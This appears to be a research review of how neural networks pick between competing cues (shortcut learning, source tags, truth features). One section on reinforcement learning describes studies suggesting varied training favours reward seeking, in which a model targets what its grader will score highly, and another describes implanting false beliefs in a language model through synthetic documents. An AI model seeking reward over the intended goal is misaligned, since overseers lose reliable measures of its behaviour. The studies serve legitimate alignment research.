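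In their experiment, a small network learned to classify coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Full-batch training reached 97.10% accuracy on new pictures sampled the same way, and training with batches of 128 reached 98.06%. Colour alone would have given 90%, so even the full-batch network must have used shape on most of the conflicts, the pictures where colour disagreed with the label. If every error fell on a conflict, the full-batch network got 29% of conflicts wrong and the mini-batch network 19%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than it would be if one network had relied on colour and the other on shape.

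Several of the theory's assumptions fit large language models badly. It uses squared error, two classes, one core feature and one shortcut, and it gives the two features separate sets of neurons. Li and colleagues checked this separation in their own network and found three neurons for shape and one for colour among the 32 in its last hidden layer. Work on superposition and matched neurons suggests that most neurons in large language models respond to a mix of features. Li and colleagues also concede that the match between their random groups and real mini-batches is "not entirely exact".

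Language models already train on mini-batches, and Ye and colleagues still found that style misleads them about roles, so batch noise alone does not ensure that models of that scale learn the intended cue. The noise may be too weak to test the theory fairly, because a batch for a large model can contain millions of tokens, which brings its gradient much closer to the average over the full dataset.

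### Reinforcement learning and varied training

The game-theoretic account covers only supervised learning, where every example comes with a right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a grader scores them. If p is the share of attempts that use strategy A, a common simplification of the dynamics is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B)

where R_A and R_B are the average rewards of A and of the alternative. A kind of starvation appears here too. If obeying whatever sounds like a user already earns full reward, R_A − R_B is zero and a model gains nothing by reading the tag. The factor p(1 − p) also makes a rare strategy slow to spread even when it earns more: at p = 0.001 it is 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. The research group Geodesic explores how starting points matter, under the heading of "rich-get-richer dynamics", in *Toy models of initialisation effects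 on RL dynamics*.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures responsible as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will score highly and does that.

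A strategy that works everywhere competes with tricks that each work in only one environment, much as a rule competes with memorised details. Suppose a model receives 1,000 rewarded updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce both the local trick and the general strategy. If the updates are spread over 100 environments, about 10 reinforce each local trick, while all 1,000 still reinforce the general strategy. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant after training even if it is very rare at first.

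Varied training favours the intended cue, the tag, over style only if it includes environments where the two cues conflict and the grader penalises the wrong choice. Suppose a model trains on cooking, law and programming, but commands in web pages never sound like a user's. Relying on style then earns as much reward as relying on the tag in all three domains. Such training favours style over any trick that works only for recipes, but gives the tag no advantage over style.

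The coloured digits are a supervised parallel. The training images came from two environments, and colour matched the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Invariant risk minimization, a method that uses such differences to discount unstable cues, reached 67.1% test accuracy without penalizing confidence. It could do so because colour's reliability differed between the environments.

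Reward-seeking is harder to separate from following the tag than reliance on style is. A model that seeks reward will respect the tag whenever it expects the grader to check for that, so adding examples where tag and style conflict doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from the intended behaviour. If the grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking even earns more reward than the intended behaviour. It earns less only where the model expects no grader, or one with different preferences, and ordinary training contains few such cases. But a strategy isn't bad just because it is general. A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

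The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version what its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compare earlier and later stages of training, so neither isolates the effect of variety.

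## Experiments with small networks and competing features

With a synthetic dataset, researchers can control how often two cues agree and how hard each is to detect, which they can't do for a text's style and its role tag in a chat corpus. They can then train a small network on the dataset and search its activations for each cue. Most of these experiments use image classifiers or networks with a few dozen numerical inputs. A core feature, which the experimenter wants the network to use, usually competes with a shortcut that is easier to extract.

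### Decoding features before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined which properties of a picture a network represents after learning to classify by one of them. In their Navon dataset, each picture shows a large letter (the shape) drawn with small copies of another letter (the texture). Each picture in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name a single property. They then froze the weights and trained linear probes on the upper layers to recover every property.

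Untrained networks already preserved much of the information. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights decoded colour perfectly. On Navon pictures, it identified shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. On Trifeature pictures, colour was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the target property easier to decode and the others harder, though accuracy on those stayed above chance.

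When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly represented the one that had been easier to decode before training. They favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to decode than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In another test, one property predicted the label perfectly and a second was only correlated with the label. Training suppressed the second property by roughly the same amount at most levels of correlation, and enhanced it slightly only when the correlation reached 0.9.

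Their last dataset replaced pictures with 32 binary inputs. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16. Extracting the hard feature from the other 16 required computing an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and so can't be predicted from either input alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was only weakly predictive. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, even though the hard feature was still more predictive.

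If the two features make independent errors, the best predictor that uses only the easy one has an average loss of 0.50, and the best predictor that uses both has a loss of 0.25. Using the hard feature therefore reduces the loss by 0.25 per example, about thirty times the upper limit of 0.008 calculated earlier for a perfect reading of the role tag. That makes it a forced distinction by any reasonable standard, but gradient descent still neglected it, so even a large Δ doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the distinction during training.

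Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label. They could decode the hard feature reliably only when behavioural tests showed that the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes recovered single input values with about 80% accuracy even when the associated feature wasn't predictive, so the network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing the feature itself.

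### Simplicity against accuracy

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the complexity of a feature as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece. In the paper's "slab" features, the two classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands need four pieces and seven need six.

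To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples and left everything else unchanged. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the slab features did not change the predictions or visibly affect the network's confidence, even when there were 249 slab features and one linear feature, all of which predicted the label perfectly.

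Four standard architectures showed the same pattern when trained on pictures that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. They used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, a classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the linear feature alone, but 100% using any one of the seven-band features. Networks trained on data with both kinds of feature reached about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. With the linear feature removed, the same networks reached 100% from the same number of examples. Their training accuracy with both kinds of feature was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised many of the examples that could not be classified from the linear feature.

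*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves results about a similar competition, in which the core feature is an XOR of two inputs and the shortcut is a third input that usually matches the label. A network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast. The resulting large margins then slow the learning of the XOR, as in gradient starvation. If exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends towards 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough training data to learn the XOR in the shortcut's absence. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR in a separate group of neurons while keeping the shortcut.

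### Measuring availability and shortcut bias

Complexity is one reason why a feature may be hard to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the broader term availability for how easily a network can extract a feature, and vary it separately from predictivity. Each of their examples has a class y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden values, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each value follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches y, so a larger μ makes it more predictive. The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

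x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c are amplifications. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. Passing a feature through several random nonlinear layers first can also make it less available.

To measure reliance, they test the trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. Let a_s be the share of these on which its answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and a_c the share on which it matches the sign of the core feature. Their measure then amounts to

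reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

A network that follows only the shortcut has a reliance of +1, and one that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, since some use of the shortcut is usually correct. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the correlation used in the experiment, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network whose answers matched both cues equally often would therefore have a shortcut bias of about 0.67.

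When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data. Networks with linear units were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a clear bias.

An image version of the experiment tested whether size has the same effect as amplification. Each picture contained a circle, whose colour encoded the shortcut, and a square, whose colour encoded the core feature. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it took up more pixels relative to the square. At an availability ratio of four, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive. The earlier logistic example assumed that style had this kind of advantage over the tag.

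Hermann and colleagues also prove a result about very wide two-layer networks, whose training a fixed kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two inputs) approximately describes. They change the amplification of each feature slightly and measure how much the pattern of predictions changes, ignoring its overall size. In a ReLU network, the difference between the sensitivities to feature 1 and feature 2 has the same sign as

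(α_1 μ_1)² − (α_2 μ_2)²

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. A predictivity of 0.8 corresponds to μ = 0.84, and 0.9 to μ = 1.28, so with these two values the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.52 times the other's. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes little variation within each class. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

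For a linear network, the theorem gives a difference of zero, which they interpret as a lack of bias. This result is weaker than it sounds because a linear kernel of this kind has only one pattern of prediction. Changing an amplification multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which the measure ignores. The predictor still gives feature i a weight of α_i²μ_i, so a cue three times as large gets nine times the weight, as in the earlier logistic example. The linear networks in their experiments probably did better because the cues disagreed often enough for the training data to determine the right weights.

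The same bias appears in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of the bird's type in the training data, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised that accuracy.

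### Features computed equally well but represented unequally

In the experiments so far, the features competed to predict one label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. In one experiment, the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A four-layer network learned both features and predicted them perfectly on held-out data.

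They measured how strongly the network represented a feature by the share of variation in its activations that the feature's value explains:

R² = 1 − E‖φ − Wf‖² / E‖φ‖²

where φ is the vector of activations with its mean removed, f is the feature's value and W is the best linear map from f to φ. In *Representation biases*, a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the figures at over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

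Learning order accounts for part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature through several different intermediate steps, which spreads the variation over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

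Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, those reported earlier explained more. There were exceptions, such as ResNets representing shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour first.

The network still used its weak representation of the hard feature to produce its answers. Adding a vector to the activations could flip its answer about the hard feature without affecting its answer about the easy one, and vice versa. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller vector, so a disturbance that destroyed that feature might leave the easy one intact. A researcher who summarised the activations by their two directions of greatest variation would miss the hard feature.

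The imbalance also affects later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, these classifiers relied much more on the easy one. So even when a network computes both features perfectly, whatever developers train on top of it can still favor the easy one.

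### When only the readout is wrong

If a network represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the last layer should be enough to fix its behaviour. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this first on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. They report accuracy on the worst-performing group, usually one in which bird and background disagree. A network trained at this level of correlation scored 73.8% on normal test pictures and 93.7% on pictures with a plain grey background. When no training picture had a wrong background, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could classify birds almost as well as ones trained on balanced data, but they often followed the background when it disagreed with the bird.

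The remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. All earlier layers stay fixed. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group before and after this step.

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
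| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 |

The results are close to those of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to minimise the worst group's loss and needs group labels for all the training data.

Retraining only the last layer doesn't always solve the problem. Image networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, usually classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with the original textures removed, which raised the share of these conflicting images classified by shape from 21.4% to 34%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

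### Why some core features survive

Shah and colleagues found networks that completely ignored a core feature, while Kirichenko and colleagues found networks that had learned one well. These findings are compatible, partly because the first concerns a network's output and the second its internal features. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test shows that the output doesn't depend on the core feature, but not whether a probe could decode it. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits above other pictures and added a probe. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and a coat or dress appeared below it, the network scored 0% on the worst group, yet a retrained last layer could identify the garment with high accuracy.

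| Experiment | How often the shortcut matched the label in training | State of the core feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary inputs, XOR core | 80% (core: 90%) | Absent |
| Digit above a garment | 100% | Decodable, with 0% accuracy under conflict |
| Bird on a background | 95% | Causally used, but often overruled under conflict |
| Separate outputs for each feature | No competition | Causally used, with perfect accuracy on its own output |

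The birds rank one level above the garments. When the scenery was removed, the original network classified birds correctly using its original last layer, so its output already depended on the birds.

How well a probe can decode the core feature depends partly on whether the training data includes examples where the digit doesn't match the label. When the digit matched 99% or 95% of the time, a probe could decode the lower picture almost as well as from a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched, the probe could still decode lower pictures of garments or other digits, but vehicles were much harder to decode.

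In Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, the network failed to compute the hard feature even though it disagreed with the easy one on some training examples (26% of them, if the features erred independently). The structure of XOR may explain this. One input of an XOR doesn't improve the prediction until the network combines it with the other, whereas a network that learns one edge of a coat already classifies coats slightly better, so gradient descent can build on that edge.

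The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, where many of the labels are kinds of bird, so they had good features for birds before they saw any misleading backgrounds. The digit networks had no such pretraining, which makes them better evidence that a network can acquire a core feature while it relies on a shortcut. A high probe score alone would not show that training produced the feature, because probes can recover a lot of information from networks with random weights, but Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the learned representation with a further baseline.

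### Optimisers and irrelevant inputs

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can also affect the outcome. Most of the theory so far concerns plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, which gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. In the earlier logistic example, if both weights took steps of equal size, style would contribute three times as much to the margin as the tag, instead of nine times.

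*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam on pictures of a digit above a vehicle, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with stochastic gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. After the researchers retrained the last layer on balanced data, it rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. Adam therefore produced a better representation of the vehicle, but the networks trained with it still mostly failed when the digit conflicted with the label until the researchers retrained the last layer.

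In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) find no such consistent advantage for Adam. They compared Adam, gradient descent with momentum, and Muon, a newer optimiser that balances updates across the directions of a weight matrix. In one task, the label was the majority of 17 independent votes, and a stronger shortcut agreed with it on about 90% of training examples. When the shortcut and the majority disagreed, networks trained with momentum were right 36% of the time, compared with 38% for Adam and 25% for Muon. With the shortcut removed from training, all three reached about 80% accuracy overall. In another task, where the shortcut was weaker, networks trained with Muon were the least sensitive to it.

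Zhang and Liu's most surprising result came from a network with 3,124 inputs, 3,044 of them unrelated to the label. The network had to learn a rule with four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, all twenty optimiser configurations stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. Zhang and Liu then fixed the weights from the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, so the inputs still reached the network but training could no longer adapt to them. Accuracy on the hardest level rose to 70.6% with momentum descent, 68.5% with Adam and 69.0% with Muon. Removing the irrelevant inputs only after normal training left accuracy near 50%.

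This intervention fixed 779,264 of the network's 800,514 parameters. The network learned the rule better with less than 3% of its former capacity, measured in adjustable parameters, probably because the extra weights had let it memorise accidental patterns in the 8,192 training examples instead. But Zhang and Liu did not compare the intervention with freezing the same number of other weights, so the number of frozen weights may matter as well as their location. The intervention also requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant. In a task with weaker signals and fewer examples of the hardest level, even removing every input outside the target rule throughout training left accuracy on that level between 50.7% and 52.4%.

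Another experiment, without shortcuts or extra inputs, trained networks to predict the product of up to twenty signs, each +1 or −1, from noisy versions of those signs. With ten signs, gradient descent with momentum reached 84.8% accuracy, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, although Muon's learning rate was the lowest tested and a lower one might have helped. With thirteen or more, all three stayed close to chance within the training budget, even though the inputs contained enough information for an ideal predictor to score between 90% and 99%.

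### From small classifiers to language models

We can't use these experiments to estimate how often language models neglect a feature they have the capacity and data to learn, because the effect sizes depend on artificial features and on a single label that both cues predict. Pretraining is closer to the setup with separate outputs, because a feature that is redundant for predicting one token may be the best predictor of another. Training therefore puts more pressure on a language model to represent such a feature than it does on an image classifier.

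Post-training then resembles fitting a new classifier to existing features. Lampinen and colleagues found a bias towards the strongly represented feature when fitting such a classifier. Style has an advantage because a model meets many styles of writing throughout pretraining, but presumably learns what a developer's role tags mean mostly from the smaller amount of chat data. However, a tag is an explicit marker, much simpler than the XOR of several inputs, so the extreme failures on XOR tasks are a poor guide to whether a model can learn to read it.

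Retraining the last layer also has no exact counterpart in a language model. The bird classifier has a single readout that weighs bird against background. A language model's last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens, and much earlier layers may already have determined whether the model will obey a command. Developers might have to change those earlier layers even if the role is perfectly decodable.

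The nearest evidence comes from the two text datasets in the table above, on which Kirichenko and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Training a new last layer raised accuracy on the worst group by 9 points to 75% on MultiNLI, and by 15 points to 70% on CivilComments. Both scores are still well below the averages over all groups, which were 82% and 87%. Group DRO, which retrains the whole model, reached only 78% and 70% on the worst group, so much of the remaining gap probably has causes other than a badly weighted last layer.

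## Experiments that add source labels to language-model training

Most language models train on both encyclopedia entries and anonymous rumours as plain text, and prediction errors on both add to the loss in the same way. Training therefore rewards a model for learning which sources are reliable only if this helps it predict something else. Researchers have studied when it helps by attaching labels, such as random strings or web addresses, to training documents and comparing what models learn from the text under each label.

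### Tags that show whether a definition is right

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (trained further) an open model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "xyz". Some training documents were questions and answers about an alias, such as one showing that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions that combined a tag, an alias and a name, such as one linking xyz to Cleopatra.

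The two tags were random six-character strings, so pretraining had given them no meaning. Definitions with the useful tag always matched the answers to questions about the alias they defined, and definitions with the misleading tag never did. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights. After this first stage, the model answered new questions about an alias better if it had seen a useful definition than if it had seen none, and slightly worse if it had seen a misleading one.

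In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and both tags now came with correct names. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those defined with the useful tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, as measured by training loss, but it relied more on those with the useful tag when answering, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model would later learn from each source.

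The experiment also included a third tag that the model first saw in the second stage. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this unfamiliar tag than on those with the useful one. The researchers can't explain this, and the useful tag did do better when they combined the two stages into one. But in the two-stage version of this test, the model seems to have learned to trust a bad source less rather than to trust a good one more.

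### When the model learns the tags

The effect depended on how reliably the tags predicted accuracy. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the tags had no effect. As the useful tag became more reliable and the misleading one less reliable, the difference in how much the model used definitions with each tag grew. At 95% reliability, the useful tag had become a proxy for accuracy that outweighed direct evidence about the alias. The model made more use of wrong definitions with the useful tag than of correct definitions with the misleading tag, even though it had trained on questions that showed which definitions were wrong.

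In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on aliases that stood for numbers from 0 to 99. Each question asked whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. With 12 training questions per alias, implicit meta-learning was weak but statistically clear. With more questions, accuracy easily reached 99%, but the definitions made no difference in either stage. The model could work out each number from the questions alone, so it didn't need to learn the definitions or the distinction between their tags.

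In the main experiment, implicit meta-learning first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Capacity may explain some of this, since all sizes received the same fine-tuning data, but at least part of the benefit of size seems to come from what the model knew before fine-tuning. A model can recognise a misleading definition only if it knows something about the person named, for example that Socrates didn't live in the UK, and smaller models know fewer such facts. The number task needs no such knowledge, and a model with only 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers showed implicit meta-learning on that task.

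The effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, and it almost disappeared when each batch contained nearly the whole dataset. This fits the game-theoretic argument that noise from small batches helps a network learn the intended cue. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the models trained with large batches may simply have learned less overall.

### Gradient alignment and selective retrieval

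Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient on a question about the same alias. After one small training step of size η on the definition, the loss on the question is

L_q(θ − ηg_d) ≈ L_q(θ) − η g_d·g_q

A training step on a definition therefore helps with the matching question to the extent that their gradients point in the same direction. According to the gradient-alignment explanation, the first stage moves the weights to a region where the gradients of definitions with the useful tag are better aligned with those of their questions. The researchers checked this on the new aliases before the model had trained on any of them. The angle between the gradients was smaller for the useful tag, but the squared distance between them was not, probably because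 the useful tag also produced longer gradients.

This measurement comes close to restating the result. If small training steps on a definition improve the answer to a question, the equation implies that the gradients for the definition and the question must be aligned. The measurement does not explain why the first stage aligns them more for one tag than for the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training with small batches favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, but the batch-size experiment supports this only weakly.

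The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to look up only the useful ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers gave the model questions about aliases and trained a linear probe to tell from its activations which tag each alias's definition had carried. The probe did no better than chance when the definitions were ordered tag, alias, name, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so the model probably doesn't need to recall the tag when it answers. It might instead search only the part of its weights where it stores useful definitions, although a probe should then be able to detect whether the search had found anything.

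If a source tag mainly affects learning, a probe applied when the model answers may find no trace of the tag. The model can treat two sources differently during training and later be unable to recover which source a belief came from.

### Why a label helps when most of the data is junk

A label can also affect how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies with randomly chosen details. A birth date has 67,200 possible values in their data, so storing one takes about 16 bits, and storing a whole biography takes about 48. They used each model's errors to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by its number of parameters. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each biography 1,000 times, and about 1 after seeing each 100 times.

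They then added junk to the training data. One eighth of the tokens still came from the useful biographies, each of which the model saw 100 times. The rest described another 100 million people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The number of useful bits stored per parameter fell by a factor of 20. A lack of parameters can't be the main reason, because the same networks recovered most of the loss when trained for longer. With 300 exposures to each useful biography, they stored a third as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. With 1,000 exposures, they still stored less than that no-junk amount, by a factor of 1.3.

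Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, even though nobody told the models what the token meant. With 300 exposures, models trained with the token matched models trained for 100 exposures without junk.

A fully trained model would have little need of this label, since it could recognise the people in the useful biographies by name. The label probably helps by reducing interference during training. Useful and junk biographies use the same templates and draw names from the same pool. Without a label, training on each junk biography changes the weights to fit details that rarely recur, which disturbs the weights that store useful facts. With a label, the network can store those facts in units that are active only when the label is present. An inactive unit receives almost no gradient, so junk biographies barely change its weights.

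Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's other results support this account. When the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The model could soon predict those biographies with confidence, after which they produced hardly any gradient. Labelling the junk instead of the useful text also worked, so the label matters because it lets the model tell the two apart.

The label is therefore worth learning even though it hardly changes the lowest loss the model could eventually reach. But the junk biographies aren't false and don't contradict the useful ones, so the label indicates which facts will come up again rather than which sources to believe.

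### When apparent credibility makes no difference

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in a much larger model and found almost none. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method often produced beliefs that the model applied in related tasks and defended when challenged.

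They then had another model rewrite the documents in four ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. These three versions implanted the false claim about equally well. The fourth replaced technical terms with everyday language, which weakened the belief on some tests. It isn't clear that credibility was responsible, because the drop was largest on a test that confronts the model with highly technical text, and the rewriting also made the documents more generic. In a separate comparison, documents worked much better if they were consistent with the false story and stated it directly, and their realism mattered much less.

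The two experiments on belief differ in several ways that could explain why only one found an effect of the source.

| | Tagged definitions | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to the source | One exact string | Names and institutions spread through the text |
| How the model could learn what the cue means | Fine-tuning in which each tag was always right or always wrong | Pretraining on mixed evidence |
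| Least credible source | A tag that had always been wrong | No named source |
| Training on each new claim | One definition, repeated ten times | 40,000 documents |

Label consistency probably explains part of the difference. A university's name also appears in press releases, satire and reports of retracted studies, so it predicts accuracy much less reliably than the tags did. In the tag experiment, less reliable tags produced a smaller effect.

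A lack of contradiction between sources is a less convincing explanation. The synthetic documents all agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one during fine-tuning. But the second stage of the tag experiment contained no contradictions either, and the tags still had an effect. The model needed contradictions to learn what the tags meant, but it could then apply what it had learned without them.

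The amount of training could also hide a difference between credible and anonymous sources. Slocum and colleagues found that a false belief usually emerges after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Suppose its strength after n documents is 1 − e^(−n/τ), with τ equal to 2,000 for a credible source and 4,000 for an anonymous one. The strengths are then 63% and 39% after 2,000 documents, but both exceed 99.99% after 40,000. This can't be the full explanation, though, because belief on the hardest tests kept rising beyond 10,000 documents, which left room for a difference to appear.

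I think the choice of sources matters at least as much as training length. None of the synthetic documents was attributed to a source with a record of being wrong, so the credibility test compared good sources with neutral ones. The tag experiment showed no advantage for a good source over an unfamiliar one when the model was asked directly for a name. Both results would make sense if models learn to discount sources with a record of being wrong and treat the rest much alike. Repeating the credibility test with only a few thousand documents, some attributed to a known hoax site, would test both this explanation and the effect of training length.

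The content of a claim clearly affected how well fine-tuning implanted it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim explained close to 60% of the variation. Fine-tuning was less effective at implanting claims that conflicted with what the model had already learned.

### How ordinary text could reward a truth feature

Ordinary text doesn't label statements as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model can still benefit from tracking truth, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and study it in a one-layer transformer.

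Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The subjects x and x′ stand for phrases like "the capital of France", and the attributes y and y′ for words like "Paris". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The model can therefore be confident about y′ when y is correct, but should spread its prediction over all the attributes when y is wrong.

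A model that has memorised every g(x) but ignores whether y was correct can only give the correct y′ a probability of about ρ each time. When the number of possible attributes is very large, checking y first lowers the loss on y′ by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the Δ of the truth distinction. It equals 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. At 0.99, about four fifths of the gain comes from the 1% of examples that are false, where a model without the distinction would be far too confident.

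The model learns in two phases. It first memorises the correct attributes, which takes few steps. Only then can it compare the attribute it expected with the one it reads, and the separation of true from false emerges more slowly. By the time the model has to predict y′, its single layer has added the following vector to its activations:

ζ(x, y) = β₁u_g(x) − β₂u_y − α₁e_x + α₂e_g⁻¹(y)

The u vectors represent attributes as outputs, the e vectors represent tokens as inputs, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. All four coefficients are positive. When they all equal 1, the terms cancel and ζ is zero if y is correct, but if y is wrong, no terms cancel and the squared length of ζ is 4.

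The model then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the whole activation vector to a fixed length. After a false statement, the leftover ζ takes up part of that length, which shrinks the scores for the next attribute and makes the prediction less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that true and false statements are linearly separable at y with normalisation but not without it. This is one way large models could acquire the truth directions that probes find in them.

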